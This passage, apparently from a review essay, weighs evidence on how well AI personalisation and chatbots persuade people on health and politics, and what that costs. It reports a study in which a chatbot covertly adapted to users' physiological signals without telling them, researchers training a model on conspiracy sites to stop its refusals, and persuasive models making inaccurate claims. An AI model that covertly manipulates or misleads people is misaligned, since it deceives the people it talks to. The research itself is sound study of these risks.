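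After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey). The memory group's model had no stored information yet, so that group's difference, if it isn't chance, must come from the model's instructions to personalise. By the end of the study the gap had narrowed considerably. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model presumptuous when it seems to know them too soon.

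Two other results point the other way. People whose model had a memory disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, and the rise was steeper than in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions. Both analyses were exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested. If the first result holds up, memory would help sustain personalisation by leading people to keep supplying the data it needs. However, the model was giving advice, not arguing for a position.

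### Learning which messages work

The rules in a traditional tailoring programme stay the same even if the passages they select don't work. A phone app can record what people do after each message and adjust which messages it sends, which might reveal matches between people and messages that no designer would have guessed.

HeartSteps, a walking app for sedentary adults, shows how researchers collect this evidence. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes the first version, which used a wrist-worn activity tracker and suggested, among other things, walks of about ten minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the first trial had 44 participants and ran for 42 days with five decision times a day, giving up to 9,240 occasions for a suggestion. On each occasion, the app checked whether the person was available. *Effect-Invariant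 Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains that someone who was already walking, for example, received nothing. If the person was available, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6 and recorded their steps over the next 30 minutes.

This design is called a micro-randomised trial. It makes a new random choice on every occasion, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person once to one version and compares the groups. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people do with and without a suggestion, and check whether the suggestion works better at home than at work, or in the morning than in the evening. In HeartSteps, suggestions immediately increased steps, but Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) note in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* that these gains diminished over time.

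The first HeartSteps trial collected data without acting on it, since the probability stayed at 0.6. A contextual bandit acts on its data as it goes along. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several of them has to decide whether to stay with the best one so far or try the others. For an app that sends messages, a contextual bandit works as follows:

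1. It records the context, such as the time, the location and the person's recent steps.
2. It estimates from earlier results how well each message would work in that context.
3. It usually chooses the message with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more.
4. It records a result, called the reward, such as the number of steps in the next half hour.
5. It updates its estimates and starts again.

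A later version of HeartSteps used Thompson sampling for the third step. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the app sent a suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated chance that sending one was better than sending nothing. If the estimated advantage of a suggestion is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that the true advantage is positive is about 58%, so the app sends a suggestion 58% of the time. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the estimated advantage stays the same, that chance rises to about 84%. The app therefore experiments a lot at first and less as the evidence builds up.

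### Whether learning beats a questionnaire

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this approach, compared a bandit directly with traditional tailoring. It randomised 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed the 7,711 who met the criteria and had enough step data. Three groups received one message a day from the same library, and a control group received none. For one group, a questionnaire about barriers to exercise determined which themes came up most often, much as in traditional tailoring. For another, a bandit chose among twelve combinations of theme and time of day, picking the one it estimated to be best 70% to 80% of the time.

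| How the app chose messages | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78 | 63 |
| By questionnaire | 58 | 75 |
| By learning from results | 296 | 210 |

The extra steps are relative to the control group, and only the bandit's advantage was statistically significant. Tailoring by questionnaire did no better than random choice, perhaps because it often sent messages that assumed people had pavements or stairs nearby. The bandit's advantage over the questionnaire was 238 steps in the first month, an effect size (d) of about 0.12, but fell to 135 steps in the second month and was no longer significant.

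Some of the bandit's advantage over random choice may have come from sending messages that work better for nearly everyone, rather than from tailoring. It sent more messages about people's ability to exercise, and more messages late in the day, than random choice did. A fairer comparison would include an algorithm that learns which message works best on average and sends it to everybody.

Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger difference among 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% with messages chosen by a bandit, by 1.6% with random messages and by 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood. But the bandit withheld the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24% for random choice, so people in its group received more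 messages, which could explain some of the difference. Extra contact also complicated the comparison in the smoking trials that Cochrane reviewed.

Song and colleagues combined a bandit with a language model. Over 28 days, 54 participants reported each day how they felt about exercise and then received a message that one of five methods had produced, with the method chosen at random each day. The messages belonged to four types, such as those stressing the benefits of exercise or the costs of inactivity. People rated 941 messages from 1 to 5 for how acceptable they found them:

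| Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with ten days of history | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.89 |
| Bandit | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |

Text from the model raised ratings by about a point, while neither the bandit nor the ten days of history made a clear difference. The templates were shorter than the model's messages, and no group received a generic message from the model, so the extra point may reflect length or quality of writing rather than personalisation. The ratings also don't show whether anyone walked more. Only 28 people completed matching motivation surveys before and after the study, and the changes were small and mixed.

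The bandit had little chance of showing what learning can do. In its published form, it predicts each rating with a sum:

predicted rating = effect of the person's context + effect of the message type

The context adds the same amount to all four message types, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares them. This bandit could learn that people prefer messages about benefits, but not that people with low confidence need a different type from people with high confidence. Learning that would require a formula with a separate effect of context for each type, and more ratings than the 374 that the two bandit methods together collected.

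Even a bandit that can personalise may only appear to do so. For one HeartSteps user, prompts appeared to work better when recent activity at that time of day had been steady. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such a pattern can arise by chance, because the algorithm's random choices shape the data it learns from. They test for this by rerunning the algorithm many times on simulated users for whom the pattern does not exist and counting how often it appears anyway.

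### Signals people don't know they are sending

A headset or a watch can pick up reactions that people never put into words. *Sensed but Not Told*, reported in November 2026, tested whether a chatbot could use them to persuade. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset for four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn, along with instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

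Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their signals (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, sensing moved their opinions 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side. That equals 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than twenty times the 0.43 points that personalisation added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval about 1 to 18 points), and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it.

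It's also unclear that reading the signals caused the difference, because the researchers switched the data and the instructions on together. In a preliminary test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% with the instructions alone and 2.8% with the data alone. The combination changed the replies, but that doesn't mean the model read people correctly. With sensing on, 68% of replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it, and a more assertive style might persuade people even if it isn't matched to their signals. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model another person's signals. If it persuaded just as well, the gain would not come from tailoring.

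Telling people about the sensing may weaken its effect. After participants were told, the advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the fall. The study also found no clear change in how far opinions moved. One participant knew about the sensing but still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

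### Weeks instead of minutes

Longer use could increase the gain from personalisation because the system gathers more data, people may come to trust it, and it can return to a subject after an argument has failed. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people came to feel closer to the model and find it more competent over the five days, but this happened just as much without personalisation.

The longest experiment on political persuasion exposed people to little persuasion. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, with a median of 54 words on it each time. The group's attitudes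 shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's by 0.36.

The weekly surveys showed no sign that repetition increased the effect at this low dose. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes did not move further. A chatbot that returned to the subject every few days might change attitudes more, or it might drive people away. Even with the restrained approach tested here, people in the persuasion group were less willing to keep using the chatbot.

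Whether repeated persuasion adds up also depends on how fast each effect fades, and the estimates vary widely:

- In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a conversation designed to improve people's view of social media had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or about 60%, remained three weeks later.
- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks.
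- *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted people again. An effect on charitable giving was undetectable after about four and a half months.

If each conversation has the same effect, e, and a share k of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total levels off at

e / (1 − k)

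If 60% of the effect survives between conversations, talking every three weeks would eventually produce a lasting shift in attitudes 2.5 times as large as the effect of one conversation, compared with only 1.16 times if 14% survives. These figures assume that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, and the fading gains in HeartSteps are a reason to doubt that.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help test this assumption. Its 770 Italian participants each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. But the study did not vary how much the model knew about them. None of these studies compared the same persuasive model with and without its memory over several months, which would show whether the gain from personalisation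 grows.

### What could raise the ceiling

Memory, trait inference and learning from results mainly improve a system's predictions. In the earlier model, better predictions bring the gain closer to the ceiling but do not raise the ceiling.

Fitting messages to the moment could raise the ceiling itself. Suppose that encouragement adds 300 steps on a person's busy days and 100 on free days, while a plan for a walk does the reverse. If half the days are busy, either message adds 200 steps on average, so even perfect knowledge of the person's usual response gives no reason to prefer one. An app that could tell which kind of day it was would get 300 steps every time. Writing y(i, t, m) for the effect of message m on person i at moment t, the best result from fitting each moment is never worse than the best from fitting each person:

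average over i and t of [max over m of y(i, t, m)] ≥ average over i of [max over m of (average over t of y(i, t, m))]

HeartSteps and the physiological chatbot both try to use this difference. A conversation can use it too, and it also expands the set of messages, since no one can write the best answer to a person's objection until that person has raised it. Longer exposure adds sequences of messages, in which an early one might make a later one more persuasive. The ceiling for two letters, or for a single political conversation, does not apply to a system that can do these things. Whether the new ceiling is much higher depends on how much the best message changes from one moment to the next, and the fading step counts and the study of 24 people provide too little evidence to estimate that.

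## Why a small gain from tailoring does not limit persuasion as a whole

The ceiling on tailoring, whether high or low, limits how much better one message can do than another. The third premise treats it as a limit on persuasion itself: if tailoring adds little, personalised AI persuades little. That does not follow, because two messages can be almost equally persuasive and both very persuasive. If a generic conversation moves opinion by 10 points and a tailored one by 10.4, the gain from tailoring is 0.4 points, but the total persuasive effect is 10.4. The gain would also be 0.4 if the two conversations moved opinion by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The total depends on what the generic message does:

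total effect of the tailored message = total effect of the generic message + gain from tailoring

In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43.

Even perfect tailoring puts no limit on the total. In the earlier formula, y(i, m) is the change that message m produces in person i. Suppose a more skilful persuader raises it by c points for every person and every message. The most that perfect tailoring could add is then

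average over i of [max over m of (y(i, m) + c)] − max over m of [average over i of (y(i, m) + c)]

If every message persuades by c points more, both terms rise by c. The c cancels, so the ceiling on tailoring does not change. Anything that works on nearly everyone, such as better evidence, has this effect.

Two of the research teams whose small effects support the first premise warn against treating those effects as the total effect of a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken report that some readers took their results to mean that persuasive messages achieve little, and call this "a misapprehension". They had deliberately left out meta-analyses that compared a message with no message, so their data contain no total effects. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues add that the gain from matching can understate or overstate the total effect. If the comparison message persuades people, the matched message achieves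 more than its gain. If the comparison message puts people off, the matched message may achieve less. For example, if the comparison message lowers a persuasion score by 3 points and the matched message does 5 points better, the matched message raises the score by 2 points in total.

The third premise could still hold if generic messages also persuade little. This is roughly true of printed help with quitting smoking, since Cochrane's figures imply that a tailored booklet leads to about two more quitters per 100 people than nothing. But most of the evidence on conversations with AI about politics contradicts this claim.

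### What raises the total effect

Hackenburg and colleagues varied many things besides personal data, so their experiments allow a direct comparison between personalisation and other ways of making a model persuasive. All figures are percentage points of opinion change.

| Change | Effect before the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
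| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A prompt that stresses facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model, with open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their own figures for GPT-4o give 48%. Smaller experiments had found no clear benefit from conversation. Part of the benefit may come from tailoring, because a model in conversation can respond to what a person has just said, and the 0.43 points don't include that. But a conversation also takes longer and contains more material. Even if the whole benefit came from adapting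 to the person, the fixed message moved opinion by 6 or 7 points without adapting to anyone.

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, although OpenAI does not publish what it changed. The 3.5-point gap between them is about eight times the gain from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues' post-training worked best on weaker models. Using a reward model to choose replies raised a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This increase is probably the source of their headline figure of a 51% boost. Training models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

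*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found the reverse, in an experiment with 835 Americans who read texts on ten political questions. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by d = 0.30, while a further stage that trained it to prefer the stronger of two arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The results may differ because this model had more room to improve than a normal chatbot. The researchers had first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive text. The experiment also shows that total effects are not always large, since GPT-4's texts, which were personalised, changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

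Prompts are easy to change, and the best one, which told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, made them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The two strategies closest to tailoring, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were among those that did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing makes the case in terms of the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader draws out the listener's experiences before arguing.

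### More claims, less accuracy

The prompt that stressed facts also led models to make the largest number of checkable claims per conversation, a measure Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. Across their eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the gain from personalisation is about the same as the increase associated with one and a half extra claims.

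The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal data. This combination moves opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. Models in these conditions made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the 16.9 extra claims would account for 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points. This calculation is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. A prompt that produces more facts may also produce clearer arguments or a more confident tone.

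Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% with other prompts and 62% with the prompt that stressed facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell with that prompt from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

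The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The falsehoods may appear because a model that has to find 25 facts for one side of an argument runs short of true ones.

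Asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt with newer models and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the prompt made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without the prompt, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

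### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions on a policy may be easier to shift than the choice of a candidate. Rand and other colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in three national elections (summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them, chosen at random. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly firmer in their support. The effect was stronger on people who had opposed that candidate. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results.

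The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Discussing policy persuaded people more than discussing the candidates' personalities. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose. But the experiments measured intentions, and a campaign can't count on voters agreeing to such a conversation.

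Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with the advertisements that campaigns already use. Their first experiment, with 12,988 Americans, included the issue of whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video from an earlier study.

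The comparison shows that the chatbots' total effect was large by the standards of ordinary campaigning, at least immediately after the conversations and among people who had agreed to take part. It does not show that AI is more persuasive per minute, because the chatbots had more time. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and 614 words from the model.

### AI against expert persuaders

A tougher comparison is between AI and skilled people using the same format. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants in the UK discussed one of ten policies by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The researchers compared the change in participants' views with the change after a chat on a neutral subject.

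| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, and the others from all three experiments together.)

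The debaters were skilled, prepared and motivated. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their 1-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance.

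The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, the AI went from about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and the difference in persuasion was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It could still read each reply and respond to it, though with less room. If its lead had come mainly from tailoring its arguments to the person, it should have kept more of that lead.

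Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Humans and AI did not clearly differ in persuasiveness once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims.

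In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI, which gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were tiny, and the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type rather than talk, as they usually do. Still, people gave away real money, so the AI changed what they did as well as what they might say in a survey.

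### Why volume might replace tailoring

Researchers knew that the amount of evidence mattered long before language models existed. Of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, only two have a prediction interval that excludes zero. One is disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique that briefly confuses people and then offers a reason to agree, but the estimate for it comes from only 14 studies. The other is using more evidence instead of less. Its average effect across 31 studies was r = 0.225 (prediction interval 0.04 to 0.40), or a d of about 0.46, which is three times the gain from tailoring in the health trials.

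The figures for evidence come from a review published in the mid-1980s, and unpublished failures could have inflated them. They also measure the difference between two messages, not the total effect of either. But this older research had already found that including evidence, now the best predictor of how persuasive a model is, was more dependable than almost any other choice a writer makes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility, which relates directly to tailoring, is that people who hear more arguments are more likely to hear the one that suits them.

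In the earlier example of the two letters for smokers, sending everyone the same letter, whether about health or money, raised the intention to quit by an average of 4 points, while perfect matching raised it by 6. Suppose the health service instead sends everyone one letter with both arguments, and smokers respond to whichever argument persuades them more and ignore the other. The average rise would also be 6 points, without anyone filling in a questionnaire. Tailoring with those two arguments could not improve on this letter, so a small gain from tailoring can mean that the generic message is already strong.

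If this is right, tailoring should help most when there is little room for extra arguments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matching had larger effects in short messages than in long ones, although short messages may also be more common in laboratory studies, where effects tend to be larger anyway. Extra arguments cannot always replace tailoring, because an argument that conflicts with someone's values may put them off instead of passing unnoticed, and a reader may give up on a long leaflet. The designers of tailored letters left out whatever did not concern the reader partly for that reason. A chatbot can spread its arguments over several replies, and people can steer it away from those they find irrelevant.

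### Arguing back less

The audience's behaviour also affects the total persuasive effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with the same instruction to argue against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

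When asked why, many people said that an AI can't hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they did less to defend their own views. This increases the total effect without any tailoring, since the model had the same instructions in both conditions. But people may be more willing to argue about immigration than about when to exercise. Their weaker defence also can't explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because participants in those experiments weren't told whether they faced an AI or a debater, although some may have guessed.

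### Where the total may still be small

The best summary evidence for a more modest view of AI persuasion is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between the persuasiveness of models and humans (g = 0.02, p = 0.53). Results varied widely between studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages instead of conversations, and five of those seven used GPT-3-generation models. Its search ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat campaign advertisements and expert persuaders.

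The meta-analysis also does not measure the total effect of AI persuasion, because its g is the difference between AI and human persuaders. A model that only matched the tournament's top performers would still move opinion by about 7 points. A small difference would show that AI persuades little only if people also persuade little.

A better reason for doubt is that the effects fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would remain after five months. The surviving 1.9 points suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change lasts, although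 the two studies used different models and issues. This lasting change is also hard to explain as people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they would have had to remember to do so months later.

Health behaviour may be harder to change than opinions. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on personalised persuasion, argues that different methods suit different goals. Information directly affects what people believe, while practising a behaviour directly affects whether they do it later. A chatbot that supplies 25 facts about smoking might therefore convince someone that they should quit without helping them get through the first week. In politics, too, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier experiments in which a model's effects on attitudes and on actions did not go together, and in which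 information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The success with donations does not show that AI can change health behaviour, because giving away part of a bonus takes a single decision, whereas quitting smoking takes months of repeated decisions.

AI could have a small total effect on health behaviour even if it has a large effect on opinions, because habits are hard to change. The small gain from tailoring is not evidence either way. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to compare a chatbot with no intervention and count the people who quit smoking, get screened or get vaccinated. The HPV programme in schools came close to such a test, and the chatbot had a large effect there.

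## Harms from small effects on many people

The fourth premise is that if the average effect is small, so is the harm. Suppose 10.0% of people act on a generic message and 10.4% act on a tailored one. Among a million people, tailoring leads 4,000 more to act. This assumed gain is modest, with a d of about 0.024, which is roughly a sixth of the average in the health trials and close to the gain in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

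Health researchers argue that a tailored letter can be worth sending even if it makes a difference to only one reader in 250, because it can go to everyone. The same arithmetic applies to a campaign against vaccination. If 10.0% of parents would refuse a vaccine after a generic leaflet and 10.4% after a tailored one, sending the tailored version to a million parents would lead 4,000 more of them to refuse. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic as a reason to fund tailoring also has to take the potential harm seriously.

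### What shrinks the total

The figure of 4,000 assumes that everyone receives the message and that the 0.4 points are a gain in behaviour. If they are a gain in stated intention, measured straight after the message, the sum needs more terms:

extra actions = people addressed × share who receive the message × gain in intention × share of the gain that lasts × share of that which becomes action

Suppose 1.7% of a million people receive the message, 40% of the 0.4-percentage-point gain lasts, and half of what lasts becomes action. The number who act is then 1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.004 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 14 people. The 1.7% is the share of targeted voters who replied to one American campaign's texting chatbot in 2026 (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The 40% is close to what remained after a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, and the half is a guess.

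Reach usually makes the biggest difference. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that some posts reach hundreds of times more people than a typical post, but hardly any are hundreds of times more persuasive.

Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines are an example of this pattern. Jennifer Allen and colleagues measured how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then predicted the effect of 13,206 links that American users saw in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered intentions more per view, but they received only 0.3% of the views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines, many of them from mainstream newspapers, lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for the flagged links. More than 50 million users saw the same story, about a healthy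 doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. In an MIT News release, Allen said that focusing on the most blatant falsehoods may miss the most harmful content. The study predicted changes in intentions and did not count missed vaccinations, but the predicted effect did not depend on the stories being tailored or false.

A short-lived effect can still matter if people act before it fades. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) tested short videos in which doctors and nurses asked Facebook users to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020. The researchers showed users much the same message in randomly chosen areas, reaching about 12 million people before the first holiday and 23 million before the second. Areas with the campaign recorded 3.5% fewer infections (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%) in a two-week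 period after the holidays. The effect covered the weeks when it was needed, though it did not seem to last beyond them.

Changing opinions cheaply may not change behaviour. In *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) found that online ads about COVID-19 vaccines shifted beliefs by close to 1%, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced. They put the cost of each additional vaccination at $5.68, but they did not count vaccinations and instead estimated them from observational data on how survey answers relate to vaccination rates.

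*Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2023) used official vaccination records instead. It found no detectable benefit from ads by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that reached more than 110 million Facebook users in Ukraine, India and Pakistan. In the two randomised trials, uptake with the ads was 0.93 times the uptake without them in Ukraine (interval 0.86 to 1.01) and 0.85 times in India (0.70 to 1.04). A rise from 10.0% to 10.4% is a relative increase of 4%, which is outside the Ukrainian interval and at the upper limit of the Indian one. The campaigns ran in late 2021 and early 2022, and Winters and colleagues think that this timing and outside events may have made the ads less effective.

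Opposing campaigns can also cancel out if they have similar reach and skill. If two parties each gain 4,000 voters, the election result stays the same. This is less reassuring in health, because a person who skips a vaccine after one campaign is still unvaccinated when the other campaign persuades someone else to get it.

### What cheap writing changes

A small gain is worth pursuing only if it costs little. With a gain of 0.4 percentage points, a sender has to tailor 250 messages for each extra action:

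cost of one extra action = extra cost of tailoring per person / 0.004

In the Japanese mammography trial, Ishikawa and colleagues spent about $6 per woman on tailored letters and $3 on plain reminders. Each additional mammogram from the tailored letters cost about $21. If tailoring had raised uptake by only 0.4 percentage points, the same extra $3 per person would have meant a cost of $750 for each additional mammogram. Other programmes have paid for tailoring without any benefit. *Cost effectiveness of interventions to promote screening for colorectal cancer* compared a tailored programme at $45 per person with a web-based one at $40, and the tailored programme was no more effective.

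Language models make writing much cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports generating a whole persuasive conversation for about five cents. If tailoring added another five cents per person, the extra action would cost $12.50 instead of $750. Many effects too small to justify paying human writers would then be worth paying for, whether the sender wanted more vaccinations or fewer.

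The cost of getting people's attention has not fallen in the same way. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for the model. The cost fell to $2.64 when they offered people a dollar to take part, and to $2.39 when they recruited on Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for money. In their experiments, about 5 percentage points of the effect remained after five weeks, so they assumed one extra vote for every 20 conversations. This gave a cost of $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

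These figures rest on very different assumptions about how well each method works outside an experiment. For the YouTube ads, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the experimental effect would survive. This was the lowest answer from 12 experts they had surveyed, whose median answer was 14%. For the chatbot, they assumed that all of it would survive, and they acknowledge that this may be too generous. Using the same share for both gives these costs per vote:

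| Share of the experimental effect that survives | YouTube ad | Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta ads | Chatbot, paid users from Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $4,780 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $341 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $48 |

The published comparison takes the ad's cost from the first row and the chatbot's from the last. A more favourable assumption may be justified for the chatbot, since people who choose to talk to it are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. But if 14% of the ad's effect survives, the ad is cheaper even when the chatbot keeps its full effect. Newer models would not close the gap. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign ad on immigration, which would lower their cost per vote by about a third.

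Few people accept an invitation to talk with a campaign's chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw an ad offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes if the full effect survived. If only 1% of the effect survived, as they assumed for YouTube, it would produce fewer than 600.

### One assistant, many users

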